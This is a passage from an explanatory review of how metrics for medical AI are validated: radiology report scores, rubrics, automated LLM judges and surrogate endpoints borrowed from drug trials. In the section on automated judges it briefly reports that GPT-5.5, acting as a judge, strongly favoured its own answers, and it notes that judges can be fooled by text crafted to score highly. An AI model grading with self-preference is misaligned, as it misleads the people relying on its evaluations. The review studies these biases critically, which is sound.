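Baharoon and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They calculated it separately for the four groups of ReXVal candidates. GREEN's tau with the number of significant errors ranged from 0.62 to 0.70, CRIMSON's from 0.61 to 0.71 and the later RadCliQ's from 0.12 to 0.35. (Tau usually runs lower than an ordinary correlation. If scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, the ceiling of 0.77 corresponds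 to a tau of about 0.56.)

The CRIMSON score therefore agreed with the radiologists only about as well as GREEN did. Weighting errors by severity did help in a more direct comparison. A plain count of the errors CRIMSON found had a tau of 0.72 to 0.74, and weighting that count by severity raised tau to 0.77 to 0.80. A plain count of the errors GREEN found also did better than the GREEN score, with a tau of 0.71 to 0.80, presumably because the radiologists' figure was also a count, whereas the GREEN score is a ratio. *RadSEM* (2026) adds that people's error counts depend on conventions. If a report misses fluid around both lungs, one radiologist may count one error and another two.

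*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem with pooling patients. In ReXVal, longer reports tend to have more errors (a tau of 0.55), so a metric can appear to agree with radiologists just by giving long reports lower scores. Comparing only reports about the same patient reduces this problem. BLEU ranked 71% of pairs as the radiologists had when all patients were pooled, but only 45%, slightly worse than guessing, when both reports in each pair were about the same patient. Pooling raised agreement with the radiologists by 7 to 26 percentage points for every metric that uses a reference report.

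*RadEval* also compared reports within the same study, and BLEU was among the best metrics in that comparison. The two results are hard to reconcile, though part of the difference may be that Schwartz and colleagues counted only false and missed findings, while *RadEval* included all significant errors. A team choosing a metric would be wise not to rely on BLEU until the difference is explained.

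Schwartz and colleagues also asked two radiologists to check 200 further reports against the X-rays. The reliability of one reader's error count was only 0.21, and that of the two readers' average was 0.35. The corresponding ceilings on a metric's correlation with the error counts are 0.46 and 0.59, so a correlation of 0.5 with the readers' average would be very good.

The choice of radiologist also affected which metrics seemed to work. On missed findings in the AI-written reports, seven of nine earlier metrics agreed with the first radiologist significantly more often than chance, but none did with the second. If the hospital had hired only the second radiologist, it might have concluded that none of the nine metrics worked.

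Radiologists can be much more consistent on a narrower task. In *RadCLARE*, two radiologists looked for errors in the text of 1,000 finished reports, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. That is a different statistic, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from reading the X-ray rather than counting mistakes in a text.

### Blank reports and other known answers

Known-answer tests avoid some of these problems because nobody has to count errors. The table combines two such tests with the same-patient comparison. In the blank-report test, Schwartz and colleagues scored an empty report against one by MAIRA-2, a publicly available model that writes reports, for 150 studies. The last column comes from 30 cases from Baharoon and colleagues in which three radiologists had agreed on the correct order of the reports.

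| Metric | Same-patient pairs ranked as radiologists ranked them | Blank report beat the AI's report | Known-order cases passed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 45% | 1% | 4 |
| BERTScore | 57.5% | 91% | 6 |
| RadGraph F1 | 65% | 7% | 5 |
| RadCliQ | Not tested | Not tested | 8 |
| GREEN | 74% | 11% | 10 |
| CRIMSON | 77% | 55% | 30 |

BLEU does best on the blank-report test because a blank report shares no words with any other report. Passing one known-answer test is therefore little evidence that a metric is good. Failing is more informative, and BERTScore's 91% should worry anyone who uses it to choose between report writers.

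CRIMSON's 55% is partly the result of a deliberate choice by its developers, who treat a report that mentions no abnormality as a normal report. Such a report gets full marks if the patient is healthy and zero otherwise. A report with more errors than correct findings scores below zero, on the grounds that a radiologist would take longer to fix it than to start from a normal template. This scoring makes sense for drafts that a radiologist will edit, but less sense for reports that another doctor will read directly, because that doctor can't tell from a blank page whether anyone looked at the X-ray.

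CRIMSON's perfect score in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Its developers wrote the cases around the principles they designed it to follow, and some cases depend on the patient's age, which the other metrics don't take into account. A metric also failed if its scores differed by more than 0.01 when the radiologists saw no meaningful difference between reports. The 77% is better evidence because it comes from the developers of a rival metric.

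That rival, RadRef, doesn't need a radiologist's report. It uses AI models to estimate which of 69 findings are visible on the X-ray, then checks the claims in the report being scored against those estimates. It ranked 73% of same-patient pairs correctly, about the same as GREEN. But it fails part of the coverage check because it doesn't account for which side a finding is on or how severe it is.

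RadRef's developers tested whether it used the X-ray by scoring reports against other patients' X-rays, and its agreement with radiologists dropped clearly. They also compared it with a deliberately crude rule that ranks whichever report mentions more findings higher. RadRef ranked the radiologist's report above MAIRA-2's in 66.5% of studies, compared with 57% for the crude rule. Against another report generator, LLaVA-Rad, the figures were 64% and 62%, so RadRef did little better there than a rule that doesn't use the image. More developers should publish a baseline like this.

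### Rubrics for written clinical answers

A chatbot's answer to a medical question usually has no single reference text to compare it with, so evaluators often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark. HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check whether an answer meets each criterion.

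OpenAI found that this grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. The comparison covered 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, not the thousands that apply to only one. It also tested only whether the grader applies the criteria as a physician would, so it can't show that the criteria capture what makes an answer good.

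*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* tests whether each rubric reproduces its author's choice of best and worst note. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, most of them from real appointments. A language model then used each rubric to score both notes three times, and the rubric passed only if every score for the best note was higher than every score for the worst. Scores of 79, 82 and 85 against 60, 71 and 78 would pass, but if the 78 were an 80, the rubric would fail.

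Of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created, 3,060 (53%) passed. A rubric unrelated to quality could pass almost half the time, because one of the two notes usually has to score higher. More encouragingly, in the 1,646 rubrics chosen for the benchmark, the best note typically scored 83 points higher than the worst on a 100-point scale. But the clinicians could see both notes when they wrote the criteria, and the study kept only rubrics that separated the two. In a fairer test, each clinician would rank some new notes, and the ranking would be compared with the rubric's.

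The study also compared these rubrics with ones written by a language model, which cost about 2 cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. For the first four versions of the note-writing tool, rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other (a tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than with rankings from the model's rubrics (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, agreement between the clinicians' rankings was lower (0.38 to 0.43), and agreement between the model's rankings and the clinicians' was at least as high (0.42 to 0.46).

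By then the notes had improved, with the typical score rising from 84% to about 95%. Notes of similar quality are harder to rank, so agreement falls, just as reliability fell in the earlier example with the worst reports removed. The model's rubrics did as well as the clinicians' only when there were fewer bad notes to find. The earlier results, which favour the clinicians' rubrics, are more relevant for a hospital that mainly wants to catch bad notes. Four of the paper's nine authors are employees or contractors of Canvas Medical, which makes the tool and funded the clinicians' work.

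Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, object to fixed rubrics because whoever writes one must decide in advance what a good answer contains. They prefer to show a physician two answers and ask which is better.

### The case for and against automated judges

The main reason to use language models as judges instead of physicians is that physicians' time is expensive. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against doing so. All three worked at the FDA, though the paper gives their own views and Sidulova has since moved to the device maker Medtronic.

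An automated judge can score far more outputs than people can, faster and at lower cost. It can also keep scoring after a device goes on sale, so a hospital might notice a decline within weeks instead of at the next planned study.

The main objection is that the judge's errors carry over into the device's results. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 2% of a device's answers are harmful, the judge flags 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7% of them. It flags 8.4% of the answers from a second device that gives twice as many harmful ones. Both figures overstate the true rate of harmful answers, and the second device looks only about a quarter worse than the first.

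A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Subtracting 5% from the first device's 6.7% and dividing by 0.85 (the difference between 90% and 5%) gives the true 2%. To learn those rates, the team still has to pay physicians to score a sample of the answers the judge scored.

Judges can also drift. If an update raises the judge's false-flag rate from 5% to 7%, the first device's reported rate rises from 6.7% to 8.7%, although the device hasn't changed. Garcia and colleagues recommend checking a judge's performance periodically for this reason. A simple way to do this would be to have the judge rescore the same physician-scored answers after every update.

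Other errors are systematic. Automated judges may give an answer a higher score because it comes first, is longer, or was written by the same model as the judge. Someone could also write text designed to get a high score it doesn't deserve. Swapping the order of the answers deals with the first bias. The FDA's discussion paper would require adjudicators to be independent, which should reduce the bias towards a judge's own model. Neither measure corrects the bias towards longer answers. Garcia and colleagues conclude that automated judges could complement people, not replace them, where safety is critical.

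Feng and colleagues tested three automated judges on 620 real clinician questions from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that doctors use to look up clinical information. They collected answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models. In 1,156 blinded comparisons, 149 physicians chose between two answers on accuracy, usefulness and three other qualities. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers on all five.

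OpenEvidence has a commercial interest in that result. The researchers declare no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and conducted it without knowing which system was which. But OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, and the questions came from its own users. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence also came first on questions from HealthBench, by a smaller margin.

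The comparison of judges is less open to that worry, because the three judges were the general-purpose models themselves and were given the same pairs of answers as the physicians. They generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about the order of the rest. The tau values that Feng and colleagues report, averaged over the five qualities, imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro put about 73% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the physicians, Claude Opus 4.8 about 63% and GPT-5.5 only 40%. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. Combining the three judges gave about 47%, which is lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

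These percentages are rough because four systems give only six pairs to put in order. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning and no tuning, and a newer or better-prepared judge might do better.

The physicians were also biased toward longer answers. On accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8's win rate was 7 percentage points above its loss rate when its answer was the longer of the two, and 21 points below it when its answer was shorter. Longer answers may contain more correct information, but the survey asked about completeness separately. A judge trained to imitate these physicians would probably learn to prefer long answers.

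The physicians also did not agree closely with one another. Pairs of physicians were within one step of each other on the five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, but two people picking points at random would be that close 52% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Because physicians agreed so little about verifiability, a judge that disagrees with them about it may not be wrong.

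### Repeat experiments in cell biology

Biologists have a known-answer test that doesn't need expert opinion. They can switch off a gene in a batch of cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. AI models are used to predict these changes for genes that nobody has switched off yet. A model can score well by predicting the average change across all experiments every time, but that prediction gives a biologist no information about any particular gene.

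A metric should rank a repeat of the real experiment above the predictions of a model that predicts the average every time. *Diversity by Design* (2025) used this test and found that common metrics often can't detect such a model.

For example, suppose switching off a gene changes the activity of 10 genes out of 1,000 by 2 units each, and the average across all experiments shows no change in any of them. Predicting the average gives a squared error of 4 on those 10 genes and zero on the other 990, or 0.04 per gene overall. A repeat experiment detects the changes in those 10 genes but has random measurement error, typically 0.3 units, on all 1,000, so its squared error is 0.09 per gene. The repeat experiment therefore scores worse than a prediction that contains no useful information.

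*Diversity by Design* corrects this by giving more weight to genes that respond strongly to the particular experiment. If only the 10 responding genes counted, the repeat would still have an error of 0.09, but the average would have an error of 4. With such weights, the paper's metrics rank the repeat first, the average second and untreated cells last. However, the weights barely penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that don't respond, so a team might want to report such false predictions separately.

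*AmbiModBench* (2026) uses a finer version of the test. It blends the average with data from an independent repeat, in varying proportions, for 490 genes in a line of leukaemia cells. A good metric should improve steadily as the share of the repeat rises. The paper also shuffles the genes' labels, so that the predicted changes are the right size but belong to the wrong genes. Two of the scores it examines don't depend on which gene is which, so they can't detect the shuffling.

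Developers now use the average as a baseline for their models. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) scores a model and the average with the same metrics, and treats a better score for the model as proof that it has learned something specific to each experiment. A worse score is harder to interpret, because in the invented example even a model as good as a real repeat would lose to the average on squared error. A team should therefore test the metric before giving up on the model.

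Radiology teams could adapt this test by using a second radiologist's report on the same X-ray as the repeat experiment and a standard "normal chest" report as the uninformative average. If a metric scored the standard report higher than the second radiologist's for patients who are ill, nobody should use it to rank AI systems that write reports.

### Benchmarks that claim to measure a broad ability

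Construct validity is harder to show when a benchmark is meant to measure something as broad as medical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and badly founded policy. The review includes a checklist for benchmark developers.

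Garcia and colleagues describe two failures that such a checklist should catch. In the first, models that did well on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams struggled with a simulated clinical exam like those medical students take. This is a coverage problem, because choosing from a list of diagnoses doesn't require deciding what to ask the patient. In the second, the scores of 51 models fell by an average of 39% after researchers made subtle changes to a programming benchmark. Much of the original score may have reflected familiarity with the questions, which is irrelevant to programming ability.

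### When experts disagree or are wrong

Some researchers build disagreement between experts into the metric. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, asked seven resident physicians to suggest diagnoses for 360 medical conversations. In its simplest form, their score divides the model's average agreement with the physicians by the physicians' average agreement with one another. A score above 1 means the model agrees with the physicians more than they agree with one another.

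Dividing a model's rate of agreement with experts by the experts' rate of agreement with one another is fairer than scoring the model against one physician, whose judgments may be unusual. But the score can also rise because the experts agree with one another less. If a model agrees with the experts 60% of the time and they agree with one another 75% of the time, it scores 0.8. If it agrees just as often with a panel whose members agree with one another only 50% of the time, it scores 1.2. Anyone using the ratio should report both agreement rates.

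Averaging answers from more experts helps only with random disagreement. Patients and professionals in the bowel cancer study wanted different things, and an average of their answers would have described neither group. When groups differ systematically like this, a team can report how well the metric matches each group's answers.

Experts can agree completely and still be wrong. If a radiologist's reference report and the AI's report both miss the same tumour, a metric that compares the two texts can't detect the mistake. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) guards against this by having two radiologists grade both the original reports and the AI's against the images. That can catch one radiologist's oversight, but not a tumour that radiologists tend to miss.

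Suppose 100 patients each have a faint tumour, and an expert panel sees 70 of the tumours. One model reports those 70, and another reports the same 70 plus 15 that the panel missed. A metric that treats the panel as correct gives the first model a perfect score and counts the second model's 15 extra detections as false alarms. Adding panel members with the same training would probably not change the result, but biopsies or patient follow-up could show that the second model was better.

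## When a better score can stand in for a better patient outcome

Even if follow-up confirms that the panel missed 15 real tumours, finding those tumours helps patients only if earlier treatment lets them live longer or better. Measuring that can take years, so developers would like to treat a better score as a sign of better outcomes. Drug researchers have long done something similar. They often judge a drug by a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because it changes sooner than the patient outcome or is easier to measure.

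A measurement can sometimes stand in for a patient outcome. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of Jardiance, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved because it affected blood glucose. Results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The best-known failure involves the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. The FDA approved them because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, but the drugs turned out to be harmful. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes follow-up trials of such a drug that found a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

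### How a better measure can go with more deaths

Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 heart patients to take a rhythm drug or not. (The figures are invented.)

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a normal rhythm | 400 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (5%) | 104 (13%) |
| Patients with an irregular rhythm | 600 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 90 (15%) | 36 (18%) |
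| All deaths | 110 | 140 |

In both groups, patients with a normal rhythm are less likely to die, so rhythm predicts an individual patient's survival. The drug doubles the number of patients with a normal rhythm, yet 30 more people die. Researchers who knew only the rhythm results and applied the death rates of untreated patients to them would have predicted 70 deaths instead of 140.

In this example, a weak heart causes both the irregular rhythm and the deaths. The drug corrects the rhythm of 400 people without strengthening their hearts, so their risk of death stays at 15%. If the drug did nothing else, there would still be 110 deaths, but it also has a side effect that kills 3% of the people who take it, which adds 30 deaths.

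Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, where a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcomes themselves worse. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains how a surrogate can predict outcomes in individual patients and still fail to predict what a treatment will do. The example includes two of these explanations, a shared cause and a direct effect of the treatment on outcomes. An AI model could have a direct effect if its false alarms took nurses away from other patients.

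They consider a third explanation arguably the most important. Doctors change a patient's care after seeing the surrogate. If drugs given before surgery fail to clear a breast tumour, the doctor may choose more aggressive treatment after surgery. When that treatment works, patients given a poor first drug can survive as long as those given a good one. Similarly, staff who see a low risk score may check a patient less often.

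A treatment can also improve the surrogate in the wrong patients. Similarly, a new scan reader that finds 15 more slow-growing tumours but misses an additional 5 aggressive ones has higher sensitivity but could still lead to more deaths.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the surrogate upwards across its whole range, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The rhythm drug meets the first two but not the third, since 13% of treated patients with a normal rhythm die, compared with 5% of untreated ones. Checking the third condition requires data on deaths.

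### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the patient outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out four criteria for checking this:

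1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the patient outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the patient outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

Prentice's own operational criteria were the third and fourth. The fourth matters most, because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. In symbols, it is f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where T is the outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. The rhythm drug passes the first three criteria but fails the fourth.

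One objection to the second criterion is that it requires the evidence a surrogate is supposed to replace. Researchers most need a surrogate when the effect on survival is still unclear. In two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, for example, the effect on survival narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.079), so strictly speaking, the time until the cancer progressed failed as a surrogate for survival.

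The fourth criterion has the opposite problem, because a small trial can easily fail to find a difference that exists. Freedman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that researchers should instead estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate / total effect)

In the ovarian cancer trials, the total effect on the logarithm of survival time was 0.149 and the effect adjusted for the surrogate was −0.051. The surrogate therefore "explained" 134% of the effect, which is hard to interpret because it is a proportion above 100%.

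*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that adjusting for a surrogate by comparing patients who happen to have the same value isn't equivalent to controlling it experimentally, because the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes. Few treatments work through a single measurable route, which is why *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement very high and probably unrealistic.

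Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol.

### Association across patients and across trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and their colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict with two measurements. The individual-level association measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome are related among patients, after adjusting for the treatment and the trial. The trial-level association measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome.

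To measure the second, researchers need several randomised trials. For each trial they estimate the effect on the surrogate (α) and the effect on the outcome (β), then see how closely the two go together across trials. In the simplest version:

trial-level R² = covariance(α, β)² / (variance of α × variance of β)

An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and an R² of 0 means that it says nothing about it. The two levels can give very different answers:

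| Setting | Surrogate | Outcome | Individual level | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No tumour left at surgery | Time without relapse or similar events | Hazard ratio 0.44 | 0.03 |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | Survival | Correlation 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time to progression | Survival | R² 0.89 | 0.94 |
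| Macular degeneration, an eye disease | Change in vision at 6 months | Change in vision at 1 year | R² 0.48 | 0.69 |

The first row comes from 12 trials with 11,955 patients. At any given time, women whose tumour had disappeared were less than half as likely to relapse or have a similar event (hazard ratio 0.44). But how much a drug raised the share of women without a tumour barely predicted how much it delayed relapse (the upper confidence limit for R² was 0.25). The FDA accepts tumour disappearance as a surrogate for accelerated approval but requires evidence on long-term outcomes for full approval.

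In the last row, the surrogate and the outcome are the same measurement taken six months apart, but the earlier one was not a reliable substitute for the later one.

The ovarian cancer figure needs some caution. There were only four trials, so the researchers mostly compared hospitals, some of which had very few patients. Estimates from so few patients largely reflect chance. Patients who go a long time without progression also tend to survive longer, so a treatment group that happens to include more of these patients will look better on both measures even if the drug does nothing. A statistical model that separates chance from real differences gave a similar R² of 0.95, but its standard error was almost six times as large.

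Agencies that decide which treatments a health system pays for also make this distinction. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote guidance from NICE, the UK agency, that an association among patients is not enough by itself. They also report that a German agency's framework uses cut-offs for validity, though they think the right cut-offs depend on the context.

It is hard to know what to do with an R² of, say, 0.7. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, suggest reporting the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a non-zero effect on the outcome. Suppose past trials imply this relationship:

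deaths prevented per 1,000 patients = 0.4 × gain in the surrogate (in percentage points) − 1

Suppose also that 95% of new trials should fall within 3 deaths per 1,000 of the prediction. The surrogate threshold effect is then 10 points, because the predicted benefit at that gain is 3 deaths prevented, which puts the bottom of the range at zero. A drug with a 6-point gain would be expected to prevent 1.4 deaths, but it could plausibly cause 1.6. In real data, the range gets wider for gains unlike those in past trials. A doctor can use this threshold more easily than an R², since the threshold is in the same units as the trial's result.

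### Applying the scheme to an AI metric

No published study appears to have estimated a trial-level association between an AI metric and patient outcomes. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* describes a workshop in Hanover where participants observed that evaluators rarely judge healthcare AI by whether it improves patient outcomes. Researchers have compared metric gains with patient outcomes in colonoscopy, mammography and sepsis care, but a single comparison can't show whether larger gains in a score go with larger gains for patients.

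The following translation is therefore an extrapolation from drug trials, not an established method:

| Drug trials | AI metrics |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Replacing one model or version with another, while staffing and procedures stay the same |
| Surrogate | The metric |
| Effect on the surrogate | The difference between the two versions' scores on the same patients |
| Trial | A randomised comparison of the two versions at one or more hospitals |
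| Effect on the outcome | The difference in patient outcomes between the two versions |

Methods for validating surrogate endpoints in drug trials carry over imperfectly to AI metrics. AUROC and net benefit are calculated across a group of patients, not measured in each one as blood pressure is, so they have no individual-level association with outcomes. Researchers could test whether patients do better when the model classifies them correctly, but the comparison would be badly confounded. Advanced disease is easy to detect and often fatal, so correct classifications could even be associated with worse outcomes.

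The scores should come from running both versions on patients whose doctors don't see the results, because acting on an alert can change whether it looks correct. Ideally, the trial would measure outcomes in different patients. Otherwise, a group that happens to include many faint tumours could both lower a model's score and worsen survival, and the two would seem linked even if improving the model did nothing for survival.

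Randomisation matters too. If researchers compared hospitals that had already bought different models, the richer ones might have both better software and better nursing.

The amount of data needed is large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients for each of the two versions it compares. Eight such trials would need about 216,000 patients. Even then, an R² of 0.64 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.93. Trials of more common outcomes, such as complications or extra days in hospital, would need fewer patients.

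It is easier to run many trials of AI than of drugs, because developers update software often and switching versions is cheap. A network of hospitals could roll out each update to its members in random order and count each rollout as a trial. After a few years, it might have enough comparisons to estimate roughly how well improvements in the score predict improvements in patient outcomes.

### Optimising for a validated metric

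Suppose a hospital network shows that versions of lung tumour detection software with higher sensitivity lead to fewer deaths. Developers then have a good reason to train and select models for sensitivity, but once they do, higher sensitivity may no longer lead to fewer deaths.

Suppose that in the versions tested, 4 of every 10 extra tumours found were fast-growing, and early surgery for these saved lives. The developer of the next version discovers that the easiest way to raise sensitivity is to detect more tiny, slow-growing tumours. Sensitivity rises by as much as before, but none of the extra tumours would have killed anyone, and some patients die or suffer complications from unnecessary surgery. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

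A similar problem arises in drug trials when a treatment works in a new way. Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer, can extend patients' lives without delaying tumour growth much. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports that their effects on progression-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer getting worse, were only modestly correlated with their effects on overall survival (0.42, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.81). Progression-free survival, the surrogate in this case, understated the benefit. An optimised AI model's score is more likely to overstate the benefit, because developers keep the changes that raise the score, whether or not patients gain.

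A network could track a measure that developers don't train on or use to select models, such as the share of extra tumours that are fast-growing. If that share drops while sensitivity rises, the old link between sensitivity and patient outcomes probably no longer holds, and the network needs new outcome data. It should also be wary of gains much larger than any in the original trials, because a surrogate threshold effect of 10 points doesn't guarantee that a gain of 30 points will help.

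### Moving to another hospital

The link can also fail when the model hasn't changed. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.98 in an analysis of 10 trials, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22. In a 2022 review, Buyse and colleagues suggest that patients in the earlier trials had few options after their cancer progressed, and that once more treatments became available, what happened after progression had more influence on survival. Similarly, better software might add little at a hospital where a second radiologist reads every scan and already catches most of what the first one misses.

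If only the patients differ, statisticians can partly correct for the difference. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adjust results from an earlier trial using the characteristics of patients in a new population. Because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, the data can't rule out a range of possible relationships. Their method calculates how useful the surrogate would be in the worst case within that range, and this figure shrinks towards zero if the surrogate might mislead. But the adjustment assumes that similar patients would have similar results in the trial and the new population.

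That assumption is doubtful for AI because a model's effect depends on what people do with its output. If radiologists review an urgent flag within an hour at one hospital and within two days at another, the same score can lead to different survival in identical patients, and no list of patient characteristics would reveal this.

Hsiao and colleagues allow the relationship between the surrogate and the outcome to differ between studies. They start with the relationship in a completed study, generate many alternatives that are "not too far away" from it, and calculate how often the treatment would do harm in a new study that measures only the surrogate. If harm appears only when the relationship changes drastically, relying on the surrogate is fairly safe. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) develops the idea for settings with several earlier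 trials. The hard part is deciding how much change is plausible. For an AI model, this would mean asking the clinicians and nurses at the new hospital how they would respond to the model.

### A chain from accuracy to outcomes

Where trials of this size are impractical, the main alternative is linked evidence. Agencies that assess diagnostic tests, such as Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee, use it when no trial has compared patients' outcomes with and without a test. Instead of measuring the whole effect at once, they join evidence from separate studies. For an AI model that finds more cases of a disease, the argument runs:

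1. The model finds patients whom current practice misses.
2. Doctors treat more of these patients because of it.
3. Treatment helps them as much as it helped the patients in trials of the treatment.
4. The extra tests and treatments don't do enough harm to cancel the benefit.
5. So patients do better overall.

Suppose a model that looks for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in an artery, finds 50 more of them in every 10,000 scans. Surgeons operate on 30 of these patients. In trials, surgery prevented a fatal rupture in 1 patient in 10, and the operation killed 1 in 30. The chain therefore predicts 3 deaths prevented and 1 caused, a net gain of 2 lives. (These figures are invented too.)

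Now suppose the aneurysms that doctors used to miss are mostly small and seldom rupture, so that surgery prevents a death in only 1 patient in 50. The 30 operations then prevent 0.6 deaths and still cause 1, so the model does slightly more harm than good, although its accuracy is the same. The break-even point is 1 death prevented for every 30 operations. This number is useful even when nobody knows the true benefit, because a surgeon may be able to judge whether the benefit is more likely to be above or below it.

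Each link has its own weak point:

| Link | Usual evidence | Premise most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tests on stored scans | The test patients and scanners resemble those at this hospital. |
| Changed decisions | Studies of doctors with and without the model | Doctors respond in a busy clinic as they did in the study. |
| Treatment effect | Randomised trials of the treatment | The extra patients are as ill as the patients in those trials. |
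| Harms | Trials and safety records | Extra work doesn't delay care for anyone else. |

For models that find more disease, the third premise is probably the weakest. Treatment trials mostly enrolled patients whose disease doctors could already detect, while the new model's extra cases are ones doctors used to miss. Those cases may be milder, or they may be at an earlier stage, when treatment works better, and we can't tell which from accuracy data alone.

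The uncertainty in each premise also compounds. If the first three are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 51%.

The second link is often the cheapest to test. A hospital could randomise whether doctors see the model's output and record what they decide. It would need about 350 aneurysm patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share offered surgery, compared with the 13,500 needed in the earlier example about deaths. If decisions don't change, there is little point in paying for the larger trial.

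Linked evidence is most convincing when a new model finds the same patients as the old one but raises fewer false alarms. The hospital then treats the same people as before, so the evidence that treatment helps them still applies, and the benefit comes from sparing others unnecessary tests. The developer has to compare the two models patient by patient, because models with equal sensitivity can each find 90 of 100 aneurysms but miss different ones. If the new model finds a different kind of patient, someone needs to study how treatment affects those patients before relying on linked evidence.

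## Cases where metric gains were compared with patient outcomes

Very few AI devices come with public evidence about patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked at every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. In three of those trials the main result was something patients experience, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. In 28 it was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and in the other three it was a measure of process, such as speed.

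To find the trials, the researchers used software to collect registration numbers from the FDA's summary page for each device. They then searched PubMed, a database of medical articles, for papers that mentioned those numbers. In a separate automated search, they looked for the names of devices and their makers alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

This method works best for trials that a developer told the FDA about before clearance. It can miss a trial that independent researchers started later, or one that nobody registered. It also doesn't count a trial that recorded deaths only as a secondary result. The earlier count of 22 randomised trials among 521 devices, which Medical Xpress (2024) also reports, suggests that the newer method missed some trials.

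Three is therefore better read as a minimum. But even if the method detected only one in ten outcome trials, the true figure would be about 30 devices, or 2%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which used the FDA's summaries of 691 devices, also found three devices that reported patient outcomes.

### Colonoscopy: more adenomas, unknown effect on cancer

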